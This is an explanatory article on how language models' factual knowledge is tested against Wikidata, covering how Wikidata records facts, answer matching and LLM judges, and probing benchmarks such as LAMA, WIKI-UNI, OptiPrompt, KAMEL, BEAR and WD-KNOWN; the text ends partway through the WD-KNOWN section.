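# Factual knowledge in language models and how it is checked against Wikidata

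## How a model's answer is checked against Wikidata

Parametric knowledge is what a language model can state without consulting a search engine or documents. It comes from training and is held in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Since 2019, many researchers have measured this knowledge by comparing models' answers with a knowledge base, a structured store of facts about entities that a program can query. An entity is a particular person, place, work, organisation or other thing. The knowledge base holds each fact as a triple of subject, property and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). A knowledge test turns these triples into prompts and compares the model's answers with the stored objects.

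Wikidata is the largest open knowledge base. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, launched it in October 2012. Volunteers and automated programs edit it, and anyone may reuse its contents. Its entries are incomplete, sometimes wrong and hard to match to free text, so a model's score on a knowledge test also depends on Wikidata and on how the model's answers are matched to its entries.

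### How Wikidata records a fact

Every entity in Wikidata has a page, called an item, whose identifier is the letter Q followed by a number. New York City, for example, is Q60. Properties such as "place of birth" have identifiers that begin with P. An identifier is the same in every language, but the names vary. The English label for Q60 is "New York City", and its aliases include "NYC" and "New York" in English and "La grosse pomme" in French. Properties have aliases too. *Falcon 2.0* (2019), which presents a tool for matching text to Wikidata, lists "husband", "wife" and "married to" as other names for the property "spouse". Names need not be unique. Two items have the label "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album.

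A statement on an item pairs a property with a value, and it can also have qualifiers, a rank and references. Wikimedia gives the example of the New York City record from February 2020, where the property "head of government" has two values. Michael Bloomberg's statement has a start date of 1 January 2002 and an end date of 31 December 2013, and Bill de Blasio's has a start date of 1 January 2014 and no end date. Without these dates, which are qualifiers, the triple (New York City, head of government, Michael Bloomberg) reads as if Bloomberg still held the office.

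Each statement has a rank, which affects which values a query returns. De Blasio's statement has the rank "preferred" and Bloomberg's has the default rank, "normal". Editors use a third rank, "deprecated", for values they know to be wrong. A property can also have several equally correct values. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* page gives the example of Barack Obama, whose two children are both values of the property "child".

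References name the source of a statement, but editors may leave them out. *DLAMA* (2023), a method for collecting test facts from different cultures, notes that many Wikidata facts have no references. A reference can also give little information. For example, the one for New York's coordinates names only the English Wikipedia.

Editors can also record that a value does not exist or that nobody knows it. Wikidata's glossary calls these marks "no value" and "unknown value". *Project SHADOW* (2024) uses the example of Iceland, which has no neighbour by land, so "no value" is the right entry for the countries it borders. A person who died in an unrecorded town would get "unknown value" for place of death. If a property is absent from an item, a program cannot tell whether the fact does not exist or an editor has not added it yet.

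By October 2026 Wikidata held more than 123 million entities, spread unevenly across subjects. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gives updated figures for July 2026 of 45.5 million scholarly articles and 77.3 million other entities. About 10% of all entities are humans and 7% are astronomical objects. An entity drawn at random has more than a one in three chance of being a scholarly article, which is one reason test builders choose their subjects and properties instead of sampling from all of Wikidata.

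Counts of the facts in Wikidata depend on the unit. Ghosh and colleagues list 1.62 billion assertions, while *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of over 12 billion facts. The version of Wikidata that programs query splits each statement, with its qualifiers and references, into several triples, which produces larger counts like the second.

The volume of scholarly data also changed how programs reach Wikidata. Bluerasberry (2026) reports in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* that the Wikimedia Foundation finished splitting the query service in two on 20 January 2026. Scholarly articles are still in the single database that people edit, but the main query service no longer returns them. A program that searches the main service for a scientist's papers therefore finds none.

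### Answers without identifiers

A language model has no numbered items like Wikidata's. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model as a box that takes in text and generates text. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection. Facts leave traces in the parameters because they help with prediction. For example, a model trained on many pages about Dante does better if it puts "Florence" after "Dante was born in". Training does not assign Florence an identifier, and research on knowledge editing investigates where in the network the traces are. "Q60", Wikidata's identifier for New York City, is only text to a model, and most writing about the city does not contain it.

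Xu and colleagues built a system that translates questions into Wikidata queries. They judged it impossible for a model to memorise the identifiers it would need, so they changed the query language to use names, such as "manufacturer" instead of P176. Unlike identifiers, names can be ambiguous. In their example, "Lincoln" may refer to the president, a car brand, a sparrow, an aircraft or one of many cities.

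### From triple to verdict

To check one fact, a researcher chooses a triple, turns it into a question, gets the model's answer, links the answer to an entity, queries Wikidata and judges the answer. A mistake at any step changes the score, and the score alone does not show whether the model or the procedure was at fault.

The Wikidata triple used to check an answer may be wrong or out of date. *FAME* (2024), a dataset for testing changes to a model's knowledge, draws on Wikidata and on DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. Of 100 FAME triples checked by hand against government websites and other sources, 96 were correct. Even a true triple can make a bad question, for example when the question has several right answers. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) built FACT-BENCH, a test of 20,000 questions, from 134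 properties that usually have a single answer. They favoured properties like "doctoral advisor" over ones like "student of", because most people have had more than one teacher. They also kept only triples whose object appears in the subject's Wikipedia article, on the reasonable assumption that every model had trained on Wikipedia.

Such filters make the verdicts more reliable, but they also narrow the test. They exclude subjects without a Wikipedia article, and many of these belong to the long tail, the large number of entities and facts that people rarely write about. A high score on the remaining questions is weak evidence of how much a model knows about the excluded subjects.

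The question must then be worded so that it has only one correct answer. Wikidata gives the birthplace of Dan Wickline as Norwalk, California, but "Where was Dan Wickline born?" has several valid answers, including "Norwalk" and "California". Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude to write more specific questions, such as one that asks for the city and state. They then checked 2,000 questions by hand and replaced 201 that were ambiguous or that Wikipedia did not support. They estimated that even a perfect model could score only about 90% on the larger, uncorrected set. Questions about offices also need a date. The answer to "Who is the mayor of New York City?" changes over time, and Wikidata stores the relevant dates in qualifiers, which a plain triple leaves out.

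The model then answers in free text, and the form of that text can affect its score. FACT-BENCH scores each response in two ways. Exact match requires the response to equal an accepted answer, while "contains" requires only that an accepted answer appear somewhere in it. With no example in the prompt, MPT-7B, a small open model, scored 3.45% by exact match and 30.35% by "contains". With one worked example, exact match rose to 28.85%, while "contains" stayed almost level at 29.85%. One example could hardly have taught the model the answers to a quarter of the test, so the rise in exact match must come from the format. However, "contains" also accepts a response that mentions four towns if one of them is right. Models may also abstain by declining to answer or saying that they do not know, and a test needs a rule for whether abstention counts as an error.

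Before a model's answer can be checked, its words have to be matched to Wikidata identifiers. The data in *Project SHADOW*, an entry to a competition in filling knowledge bases with language models, include both names and identifiers, listing Belize's neighbours as Guatemala (Q774) and Mexico (Q96). A model that answers "Guatemala" supplies only the name, and a program called an entity linker has to find the item. For the question "What car models does GM make?", the linker that Xu and colleagues used found General Motors but missed "automobile model", which is also an item in Wikidata. Their system can recover by looking the words up, and if several items match, it takes the most popular one. This is a reasonable guess, but it picks the wrong item whenever the question concerns a more obscure one with the same name.

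Many tests skip linking and compare the answer with the label and aliases as strings. A correct answer then fails if nobody has entered the name it uses as an alias. A wrong answer can also pass, because two items can share a name. "New York" is an alias of the city and also the name of the state, so a matching string does not show which of the two the model's answer refers to.

A test built from a known triple already includes one correct object, but finding any others requires a query. Programs query Wikidata in SPARQL, a language for describing a pattern of triples with a blank in it. For the question about cars, the query returns every x that is an automobile model and has General Motors as its manufacturer. A query that uses the wrong property returns a well-formed answer to a different question. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the system looked up the filming location of *A Bronx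 Tale* when the user wanted to know where the film is set.

A suitable property may also have missing or incomplete values. Wikidata links writers to their books through the property "notable works" on the writer's item and the property "author" on each book's item. Xu and colleagues used "author" for their test because "notable works" is missing for some writers and often incomplete for others.

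The verdict can come from a string comparison, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides whether an answer matches a reference or whether a text supports the answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) prints the full instructions for one such judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, a list of other acceptable answers and the response. It must accept equivalent names, spellings and date formats, allow extra details that do not contradict the reference answer, and reject a response that offers several possibilities without choosing one. It replies only "correct" or "incorrect". This method avoids most of the problems with exact match and "contains".

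LLM judges make mistakes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones, in a trial on 500 single facts. A judge's errors can also lean to one side instead of cancelling out. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, compared a judge with human graders on answers from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The two agreed in 88.3% of cases. The judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in 0.9%. GPT-4o therefore scored 72% by the human verdicts and 62.1% by the judge's. These figures may not carry over to Wikidata, because legal answers are longer and more open to dispute than a birthplace. However, some of the rejected answers were true but not specific enough, and judges probably make that kind of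 error on Wikidata facts too.

Place names often make a model's answer broader or narrower than the reference answer from Wikidata. If Wikidata gives Brooklyn as a singer's place of birth and the model answers "New York", the answer is true but less exact than the reference. If Wikidata gives New York and the model answers "Brooklyn", the answer is more exact. A string comparison rejects both. The instructions in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* let the judge accept answers that are broader or narrower than the reference, as well as answers that are vague but correct. Whether that is too lenient depends on what the question was meant to find out, and two tests with different rules for such answers will give the same model different scores.

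A judge cannot make up for a reference that lacks a correct answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges that rely only on references inherit their gaps, and cites evidence that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers. Adding more judges does not help, since they all use the same list. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of three models from three companies, but during its development some answer lists still lacked valid synonyms. These gaps were found because many of the tested models kept giving the same unlisted word.

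### What WikiFact accepts

WikiFact, a test in the *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), checks a model's answers against Wikidata. Liang and colleagues picked 86 properties from 12 domains, including law, economics and biomedicine, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each, such as "The capital of France is". They took triples from a January 2022 copy of Wikidata, removed those whose subject or object had no Wikipedia page, and sampled 1,000 for each property. Each prompt includes five completed examples before the sentence to be filled in. The score is the share of prompts for which the model's top prediction is right. A more lenient version accepts a right answer anywhere in the top five.

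Liang and colleagues recognised that a prompt may have several right answers, either because several objects fit or because one object has several names. WikiFact therefore accepts any alias of any listed object. For a prompt about Obama's children, a completion would pass if it matched the name or any alias of either daughter.

WikiFact's rule removes many false rejections, but it makes questions about properties with many values easier. *Project SHADOW* counts 224 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and under this rule a model that can name one of them gets the same credit as a model that can name them all. The rule still rejects "New York" when Wikidata lists "Brooklyn", because the two are different items with different aliases. It also rejects true answers that Wikidata does not list.

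### When the fact is missing

Whether a model's answer should count as wrong when it is missing from Wikidata depends on how missing facts are treated. Traditional databases follow the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact absent from the database as false. This works for an airline, since a passenger who is not in the booking system has no seat. Knowledge bases usually follow the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, so it may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) illustrates this with Bob Dylan. Even if a knowledge base contains 500 of Dylan's songs, the answer to whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu is still "maybe", unless the knowledge base names another composer.

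The open-world assumption fits Wikidata better, but a test that follows it can rarely mark an answer wrong. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes a compromise that keeps the open-world assumption in general but applies the closed-world assumption to certain properties. The partial completeness assumption is one such rule, applied separately to each subject. If the knowledge base lists any value for a subject and property, the checker treats the list as complete and marks every other value false. If it lists none, the checker gives no verdict.

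Checking a model's answer against Wikidata works well for a birthplace, because a person has only one. It also works for the neighbours of Belize, because Wikidata lists both. It works badly for a writer's books or an actor's films, because editors may have entered only a few titles. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys ways to estimate whether a list is complete, using statistical patterns in the knowledge base or hints in text. A "no value" mark means there is nothing to list, so a model that names a land neighbour for Iceland is wrong.

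### Precision and coverage

Two measures summarise the verdicts when a question has several answers. Let M be the set of statements that the model makes and R the set of facts in the reference. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference supports, and coverage is the share of the reference's facts that the model states:

precision = |M ∩ R| / |M|

coverage = |M ∩ R| / |R|

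The vertical bars count the members of a set, and M ∩ R is the set of facts that appear in both M and R. Most papers call coverage "recall", which can be confused with the ordinary meaning of the word, producing a stored fact when asked.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the check treats gaps in Wikidata. In an invented example, a writer has published 5 books, and Wikidata lists 3 of them. A model asked for the writer's books names 4 titles. Two are on Wikidata's list, one is a real book missing from the list, and one does not exist.

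| Treatment of the two unlisted titles | Titles supported | Titles counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count as false | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Both count as unknown, and the check ignores them | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Someone establishes the truth about each | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The closed-world assumption gives 50%, and so does the partial completeness assumption, because Wikidata lists at least one book. This figure is too low because it counts a gap in Wikidata as the model's error. Ignoring the unlisted titles gives 100%, which is too high. A bigger problem is that this method can't mark any title false, so any model that names at least one listed book scores 100%, however many others it makes up. To get 75%, someone has to look for the two unlisted titles outside Wikidata.

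The incomplete list also affects coverage. The model names 2 of the 3 books on Wikidata's list, a coverage of 2/3, but 3 of the 5 books the writer published, a coverage of 3/5. Here the incomplete list makes coverage slightly too high, but it can also make it too low. A model that named only the two books missing from Wikidata would have a coverage of 0 against the list and 2/5 against all five books.

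## The LAMA test and guessing

LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis, was the first widely used knowledge test to draw on Wikidata. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, where they asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base. The best model they tested was BERT-large, released by Google in 2018 with 340 million parameters. BERT-large's scores are now outdated, because current models are far larger and can state many more facts. LAMA still matters because of later research on how much of BERT's score came from knowledge and how much from guessing.

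### Filling in a blank

BERT is a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. LAMA uses the same task as a test. For each Wikidata property, which papers on these tests usually call a "relation", Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence, such as "X was born in Y". To test the triple (Dante, place of birth, Florence), a program replaces X with "Dante" and Y with a blank. The model gives each word in a fixed list a probability of filling the blank, and the program ranks the words by probability. The list contains the about 21,000 words that the vocabularies of all the tested models share.

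Petroni and colleagues say that a model "knows" a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence expressing that fact. Their main measure, called "precision at one", is the share of blanks for which the model ranks the right word first. This is the same as accuracy, since the model has to fill every blank. The score for a whole source is the average of the scores for its properties.

LAMA takes its facts from four sources. Google-RE contains facts that people extracted from Wikipedia, and LAMA uses its places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. T-REx consists of Wikidata triples that a program matched to sentences in Wikipedia, and LAMA uses at most 1,000 of them for each property. ConceptNet is a collection of common-sense statements, such as "ravens can fly". SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and Petroni and colleagues rewrote 305 of them as sentences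 with a blank, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

| Source | Facts | Properties | BERT-large | Most common answer | System that reads text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | 10.5% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 41 | 32.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | 19.2% | 4.8% | not tested |
| SQuAD | 305 | none | 17.4% | not tested | 37.5% |

The "most common answer" column gives the score of a program that always answers with the property's most frequent object in the test. The last column gives the scores of a relation extractor on Google-RE and T-REx, and of DrQA on SQuAD. The relation extractor is a program that pulls triples out of sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences that express the tested facts and did the entity linking for it. When it had to link entities itself by matching strings, its T-REx score fell from 33.8%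 to 6.1%. DrQA searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the articles it finds.

BERT-large nearly matched the extractor on T-REx without being given any text to read. Petroni and colleagues suggested that models trained on larger collections of text might one day replace knowledge bases extracted from text. They also warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

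Most later research uses only the T-REx part, and from here on "LAMA" refers to that part. BERT-large averaged 32.3% on it, but its scores varied widely between properties. On the two properties about capitals, it scored 74.5%, while always giving the property's most common answer, regardless of the subject, scored 1.8%. On the 23 properties where many subjects share one object, such as place of birth, the scores were 34.2% and 23.9%. On the 16 properties where a subject can have several objects, they were 24.3% and 22.0%. BERT-large therefore did only somewhat better than the most common answer on most of LAMA. That alone does not show that BERT was guessing, because two systems can get similar scores by answering different questions correctly.

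### Guessing from a name

A model can sometimes guess an answer from the subject's name. *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates this with the sentence "The native language of [name] is ___" and four French actors. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, correctly fills the blank with "French" for Jean Marais. But it gives "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian, "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "Kurdish" for Kad Merad. These three errors suggest that the correct answer also came from the sound of the name.

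Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), a subset of LAMA, by applying two filters. The first deletes a triple if the object's name appears inside the subject's name, as in (Fiat Multipla, manufacturer, Fiat). The second applies to triples about people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. It splits the person's name into words and uses BERT to complete a sentence for each one, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". It deletes the triple if the right answer is among BERT's top three predictions for any part of the name.

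The filters lowered BERT's average scores by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between properties:

| Property | Questions before | Questions after | BERT-large before | BERT-large after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 87.5% | 40.8% |
| Native language | 977 | 415 | 78.2% | 58.6% |
| Place of death | 953 | 656 | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| Place of birth | 944 | 728 | 22.2% | 11.7% |
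| Capital of | 234 | 218 | 82.1% | 83.5% |

BERT-large's score for "capital of" did not fall, so names explain little of its success on that relation, though they explain much of its success on manufacturers.

The second filter deletes a question whenever the answer can be guessed from the name, even if BERT also knew the fact. For example, BERT may well have read that Jean Marais was French. A score on LAMA-UHN therefore measures BERT's accuracy on questions where this shortcut fails, not the share of facts it knew. The remaining questions could also be harder, but a second experiment by Poerner and colleagues makes that less likely, at least for native languages. They replaced the name in BERT's input with a numerical representation of the entity, learned from Wikipedia. The base version of this model answered "French" for all four actors. After filtering, the large version's score for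 native languages fell only from 84.4% to 81.2%, while the original BERT-large's score fell by almost 20 points.

### Guessing the usual answer

For some properties in LAMA, one answer is right most of the time. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) report in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that the correct answer is French for 60% of the native-language questions and Antarctica for 72% of the continent questions. A model that favours these answers scores well without using any information about the particular person or place.

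Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test, WIKI-UNI, to see how far BERT depended on such answers. It uses the same 41 properties as LAMA, but within each property every object is the right answer equally often. On average, a property's five most common objects are the right answers to 48.0% of its questions in LAMA and 7.8% in WIKI-UNI. If BERT were retrieving facts, its answers should have become more varied too, but its five most frequent answers still made up 52.2% of its responses on WIKI-UNI, compared with 57.9% on LAMA. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

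Cao and colleagues then removed the subject as well, leaving sentences such as "___ was born in ___", so BERT could respond only to the wording. For more than half of the properties, these answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the ones BERT gave when the subject was present. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", by which they mean that the sentence suggests a set of likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence on the choice.

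This evidence is stronger than the similarity between BERT's score and the score from always giving the most common answer, because it is based on BERT's actual answers. It does not show that BERT knew nothing. Always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT-large scored almost ten times that. Some of the fall from 30.4% may also be due to harder questions. Spreading the answers evenly means asking about more places that people seldom write about, and these questions are harder even for a model that relies on knowledge.

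### Better prompts and the lower bound

Guessing makes a score too high, but a badly worded prompt can make it too low by missing facts the model knows. For this reason, Petroni and colleagues argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on a model's knowledge. For example, both versions of BERT scored 0.0% on citizenship with the prompt "X is Y citizen". The expected answer for the Norwegian Jens Evensen is "Norway", the object's name in Wikidata, but the sentence needs an adjective. BERT-base answered "Danish", which is wrong, but "Norwegian" would also have been marked wrong.

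Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched automatically for better prompts in two ways. One method collected Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple, and used the words linking them as a prompt. The other translated a prompt into German and back to get paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues ranked the prompts on Wikidata triples that are not in LAMA. With the best single prompt for each property, BERT-large's score rose from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9%. When a fact counted as known if any prompt produced the right answer, the score was 56.1%. This last figure overstates what the model knows, because a model that has dozens of attempts at a question will sometimes guess correctly.

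Very small changes in wording could affect accuracy. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the sentence "X plays in Y position" raised accuracy on athletes' positions by 23.2 points. The change adds no information about any athlete, so BERT must already have been able to produce the additional correct answers. It is less clear whether those answers reflect knowledge, because a new wording can also make the most common answer more likely. In an example from Zhong and colleagues for the property "position held", changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" made BERT-base answer "bishop" for 50.9% of the subjects instead of 9.5%. The right answer was "bishop" for 27.3%.

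Jiang and colleagues reported a second measure that gives less credit for common answers. They calculated accuracy separately for each distinct object and averaged the results, so "French" counts no more than any other language. Under this measure, always giving the most common answer scores 2.2% instead of 22.0%. BERT-large's gain from the best combination of prompts also shrinks, from 11.6 points to 5.0.

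Cao and colleagues found that some of the improved prompts did not express the property they were supposed to test. For "work location", the sentence "X was born in Y" scored 40.3%, while "X used to work in Y" scored 11.0%. For "instance of", which states what kind of thing an item is, "X is a small Y" scored 52.6% and "X is a Y" scored 30.2%. The higher-scoring sentences suited the answers that were common in LAMA. In general, a prompt scored higher when the mix of answers BERT gave with the subject left out was closer to the mix of correct answers in LAMA.

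Zhong and colleagues tested this problem directly with an untrained network. Their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the numerical vectors that a model receives in place of words, tuning them on up to 1,000 Wikidata triples per property, none of them in LAMA. OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for a string of words. To check whether the tuning itself was supplying answers, Zhong and colleagues applied OptiPrompt to a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which had not been trained on any text and stored no facts. It still scored 19.9% on a slightly reduced version of LAMA, where the trained BERT-base scored 50.8%. Nearly all of the untrained network's correct answers were the most common answer for the property.

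Simple statistics on the tuning triples gave similar results without any language model. Always choosing the most common object scored 17.3%. A program that also looked at the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA in two. They called a fact "easy" if the program that used names, or either of two networks whose pretrained knowledge they had wholly or partly erased, could predict it after training on the tuning triples. The rest were "hard". The scores for BERT-base show where the improvements came from:

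| Facts | Number | Hand-written prompt, from LAMA | Best single prompt, Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,546 | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 23,493 | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 34,039 | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

Compared with the hand-written prompts, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the easy facts and only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 and 8.7 points, respectively. OptiPrompt probably reached some knowledge that the hand-written prompts missed, but most of its improvement was on facts that a system can predict from patterns. The split does not cleanly separate guessing from knowledge, because BERT may have stored many of the easy facts, and Zhong and colleagues accept that some hard ones may be predictable in ways they did not try.

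The lower-bound argument therefore holds only in part. Petroni and colleagues were right that a model may know a fact even when it fails the prompt, as the citizenship sentence shows. But a score is a lower bound only if every correct answer reflects knowledge, and neither hand-written nor tuned prompts meet that condition, so LAMA's scores can be too low for some properties and too high for others.

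Later tests use several prompts for each fact. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) presents *BELIEF*, a set of tests that measures both how accurate a model's answers are and how consistent they are across many wordings. The tests cover BERT-like and newer models, and the results again indicate that models hold more knowledge than the best single prompt brings out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored from facts it can recall when asked.

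### Negated and misprimed sentences

If BERT filled blanks by retrieving facts, adding "not" to a sentence should change its answers. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) negated each LAMA sentence and compared the answers. BERT-large completes both "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___" and "Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of ___" with "Moscow". It also completes "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Its top answer was the same with and without the negation in 45.0% of cases for properties such as place of birth, 54.2% for properties with several objects, and 22.7% for the two properties about capitals. Other models did worse, and one version of ELMo, an older type of language model, repeated its answer in up to 89.4% of cases.

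Kassner and Schütze also tried to distract BERT-large on questions it had answered correctly. They put a wrong answer, which they call a misprime, and a question mark in front of the sentence. Given "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", BERT-large answered "Kiev". They took the misprimes from near the top of BERT's original ranking, but used only words to which it had given a clearly lower probability than the right answer. Among 7,034 correct answers for properties such as place of birth, 59.9% became wrong after such a misprime, and 41.2% still did when 20 neutral sentences separated the misprime from the question. A randomly chosen word made 22.1% of the answers wrong.

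Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT's answers look more like shallow pattern matching than recall of facts. The misprimes support this well, since the right answer was still available and one irrelevant word was enough to displace it. The negated sentences are harder to interpret, because a model can store a link between Alexine and Moscow and still misunderstand a sentence that denies it. They do show that BERT handled "not" badly, but "was not born in" also has thousands of true completions, and LAMA gives the model no way to abstain. In a further experiment with invented facts, BERT learned to tell true sentences from false ones perfectly after being trained for that task. Its trouble with negation came from its training, and the result does not apply to later models trained differently.

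### Answers of more than one word

LAMA accepts only objects that are a single token, the unit in which a model reads and writes text, which can be a whole word or a piece of one. Petroni and colleagues chose this limit because BERT fills one blank with one token, and allowing longer answers would have required further choices that affect the score, such as how many blanks to provide. The limit excludes many ordinary facts. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) checked the names of 194 United Nations member states in *BEAR*. The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits 32% of the names, including "Togo", into several tokens, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, splits 88%. A comparison of several models has to drop every answer that any of them splits.

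The answers that remain are mostly common words, such as the names of countries and large cities. This makes guessing easier, because a list of 21,000 words may contain only a few plausible candidates for a given blank. The limit also ruled out a fair test of the models that soon replaced BERT. Models like GPT write text from left to right and do not fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence.

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) removed the limit by letting the model write its answer. The test covers 234 Wikidata properties, with 200 questions for each. Answers can be any number of words long, and some are numbers. A question can have up to ten correct answers. Like WikiFact, KAMEL accepts Wikidata's aliases. Each prompt includes worked examples that show the model how to separate its answers with semicolons.

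Because a question can have several answers, KAMEL measures both precision and coverage. Kalo and Fichtel illustrate this with the languages that the actor Natalie Portman speaks. Wikidata lists English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that answers "English; Spanish; French; Italian" has three right out of four, a precision of 75%, and three of the five listed languages, a coverage of 60%. KAMEL combines the two in a measure called F1:

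F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

For this answer F1 is about 67%. KAMEL treats Italian as false because Wikidata does not list it.

Kalo and Fichtel tested five models that write from left to right, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The best F1 was 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL, where scores on individual properties ranged from 0% to 93%. They take this as evidence that LAMA overestimated what models know. The result supports this to some extent, but KAMEL also has longer answers, subjects that are often obscure, and some questions that require the model to list several objects. How much each of these differences contributed to the 35-point gap, and how much came from guessing, cannot be determined from the gap alone.

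BEAR deals with longer answers differently, by turning each question into a choice between complete sentences. For the capital of Uganda, a program writes "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and so on. The model assigns a probability to each sentence, and its answer is the sentence with the highest one. For a model that writes from left to right, the logarithm of a sentence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

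log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens, and each term after the first depends on the tokens before it. In Wiland and colleagues' example, Kampala has the highest score, −6.2, and so ranks first, ahead of Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8). For models like BERT, the program hides each token in turn and adds up the results to get a comparable score. The method therefore works for both types of model and for answers of any length.

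Wiland and colleagues also chose the facts with LAMA's faults in mind. BEAR has 7,731 questions on 60 properties, and within each property every answer is correct equally often. Each question has one correct answer and three wordings. They left out properties whose values change often or whose lists in Wikidata tend to be incomplete. They preferred well-known subjects, which removes entries like the tiny islands that made Antarctica the most common answer for continent in LAMA. They also excluded subjects whose names contain or closely resemble the answer, but this filter compares spellings, so it would not catch a name that merely sounds French.

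Random guessing scores 4.7% on BEAR. BERT-large scored 19.9%, well below its LAMA score, even though BEAR has at most 60 answer options per question and LAMA has about 21,000. When Wiland and colleagues used the same scoring method for both tests on the properties they share, BEAR was still harder. Llama-2-13b, a 2023 model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, scored 66.9% on BEAR, the highest of the 22 models tested. Wording still affected some models. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals dropped by about 80% when "governmental seat" replaced "capital" in the sentence, while the Llama 2 models' accuracy did not drop.

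A BEAR score is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often a model would give the right answer unprompted, since picking Kampala from a list is easier than producing it. The program behind BEAR, LM-PUB-QUIZ, which its developers described in a separate 2025 paper, lets researchers compare models of different sizes, or one model before and after further training. It needs the probability of each token in a given sentence, which anyone can calculate for a model with public weights, but not for a commercial service that returns only text.

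Models newer than BERT are still sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing only the wrong options in multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by about 12% to 13%. The effect was smaller but still clear in the strongest current models.

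## WD-KNOWN, Head-to-Tail and the choice of facts to ask about

A model's score on a knowledge test depends on which facts the test asks about. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, and every subject in LAMA has a Wikipedia page, but many Wikidata items don't. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested BERT on facts drawn at random from Wikidata.

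Veseli and colleagues kept LAMA's 41 properties and drew up to 100,000 subjects for each, or all of them if Wikidata had fewer. For each subject they collected every value that Wikidata lists, so that a correct second value would not count as an error. The resulting test, WD-KNOWN, has 3,992,386 triples about almost 3 million subjects, more than 100 times as many triples as LAMA. In a summary of their work, they report that LAMA's entities have many more links and much longer Wikipedia pages on average. WD-KNOWN is a random sample within each property but not of Wikidata as a whole, because citizenship, with 4.2 million statements in Wikidata, and native language, with about 265,000, each contribute at most 100,000 subjects.

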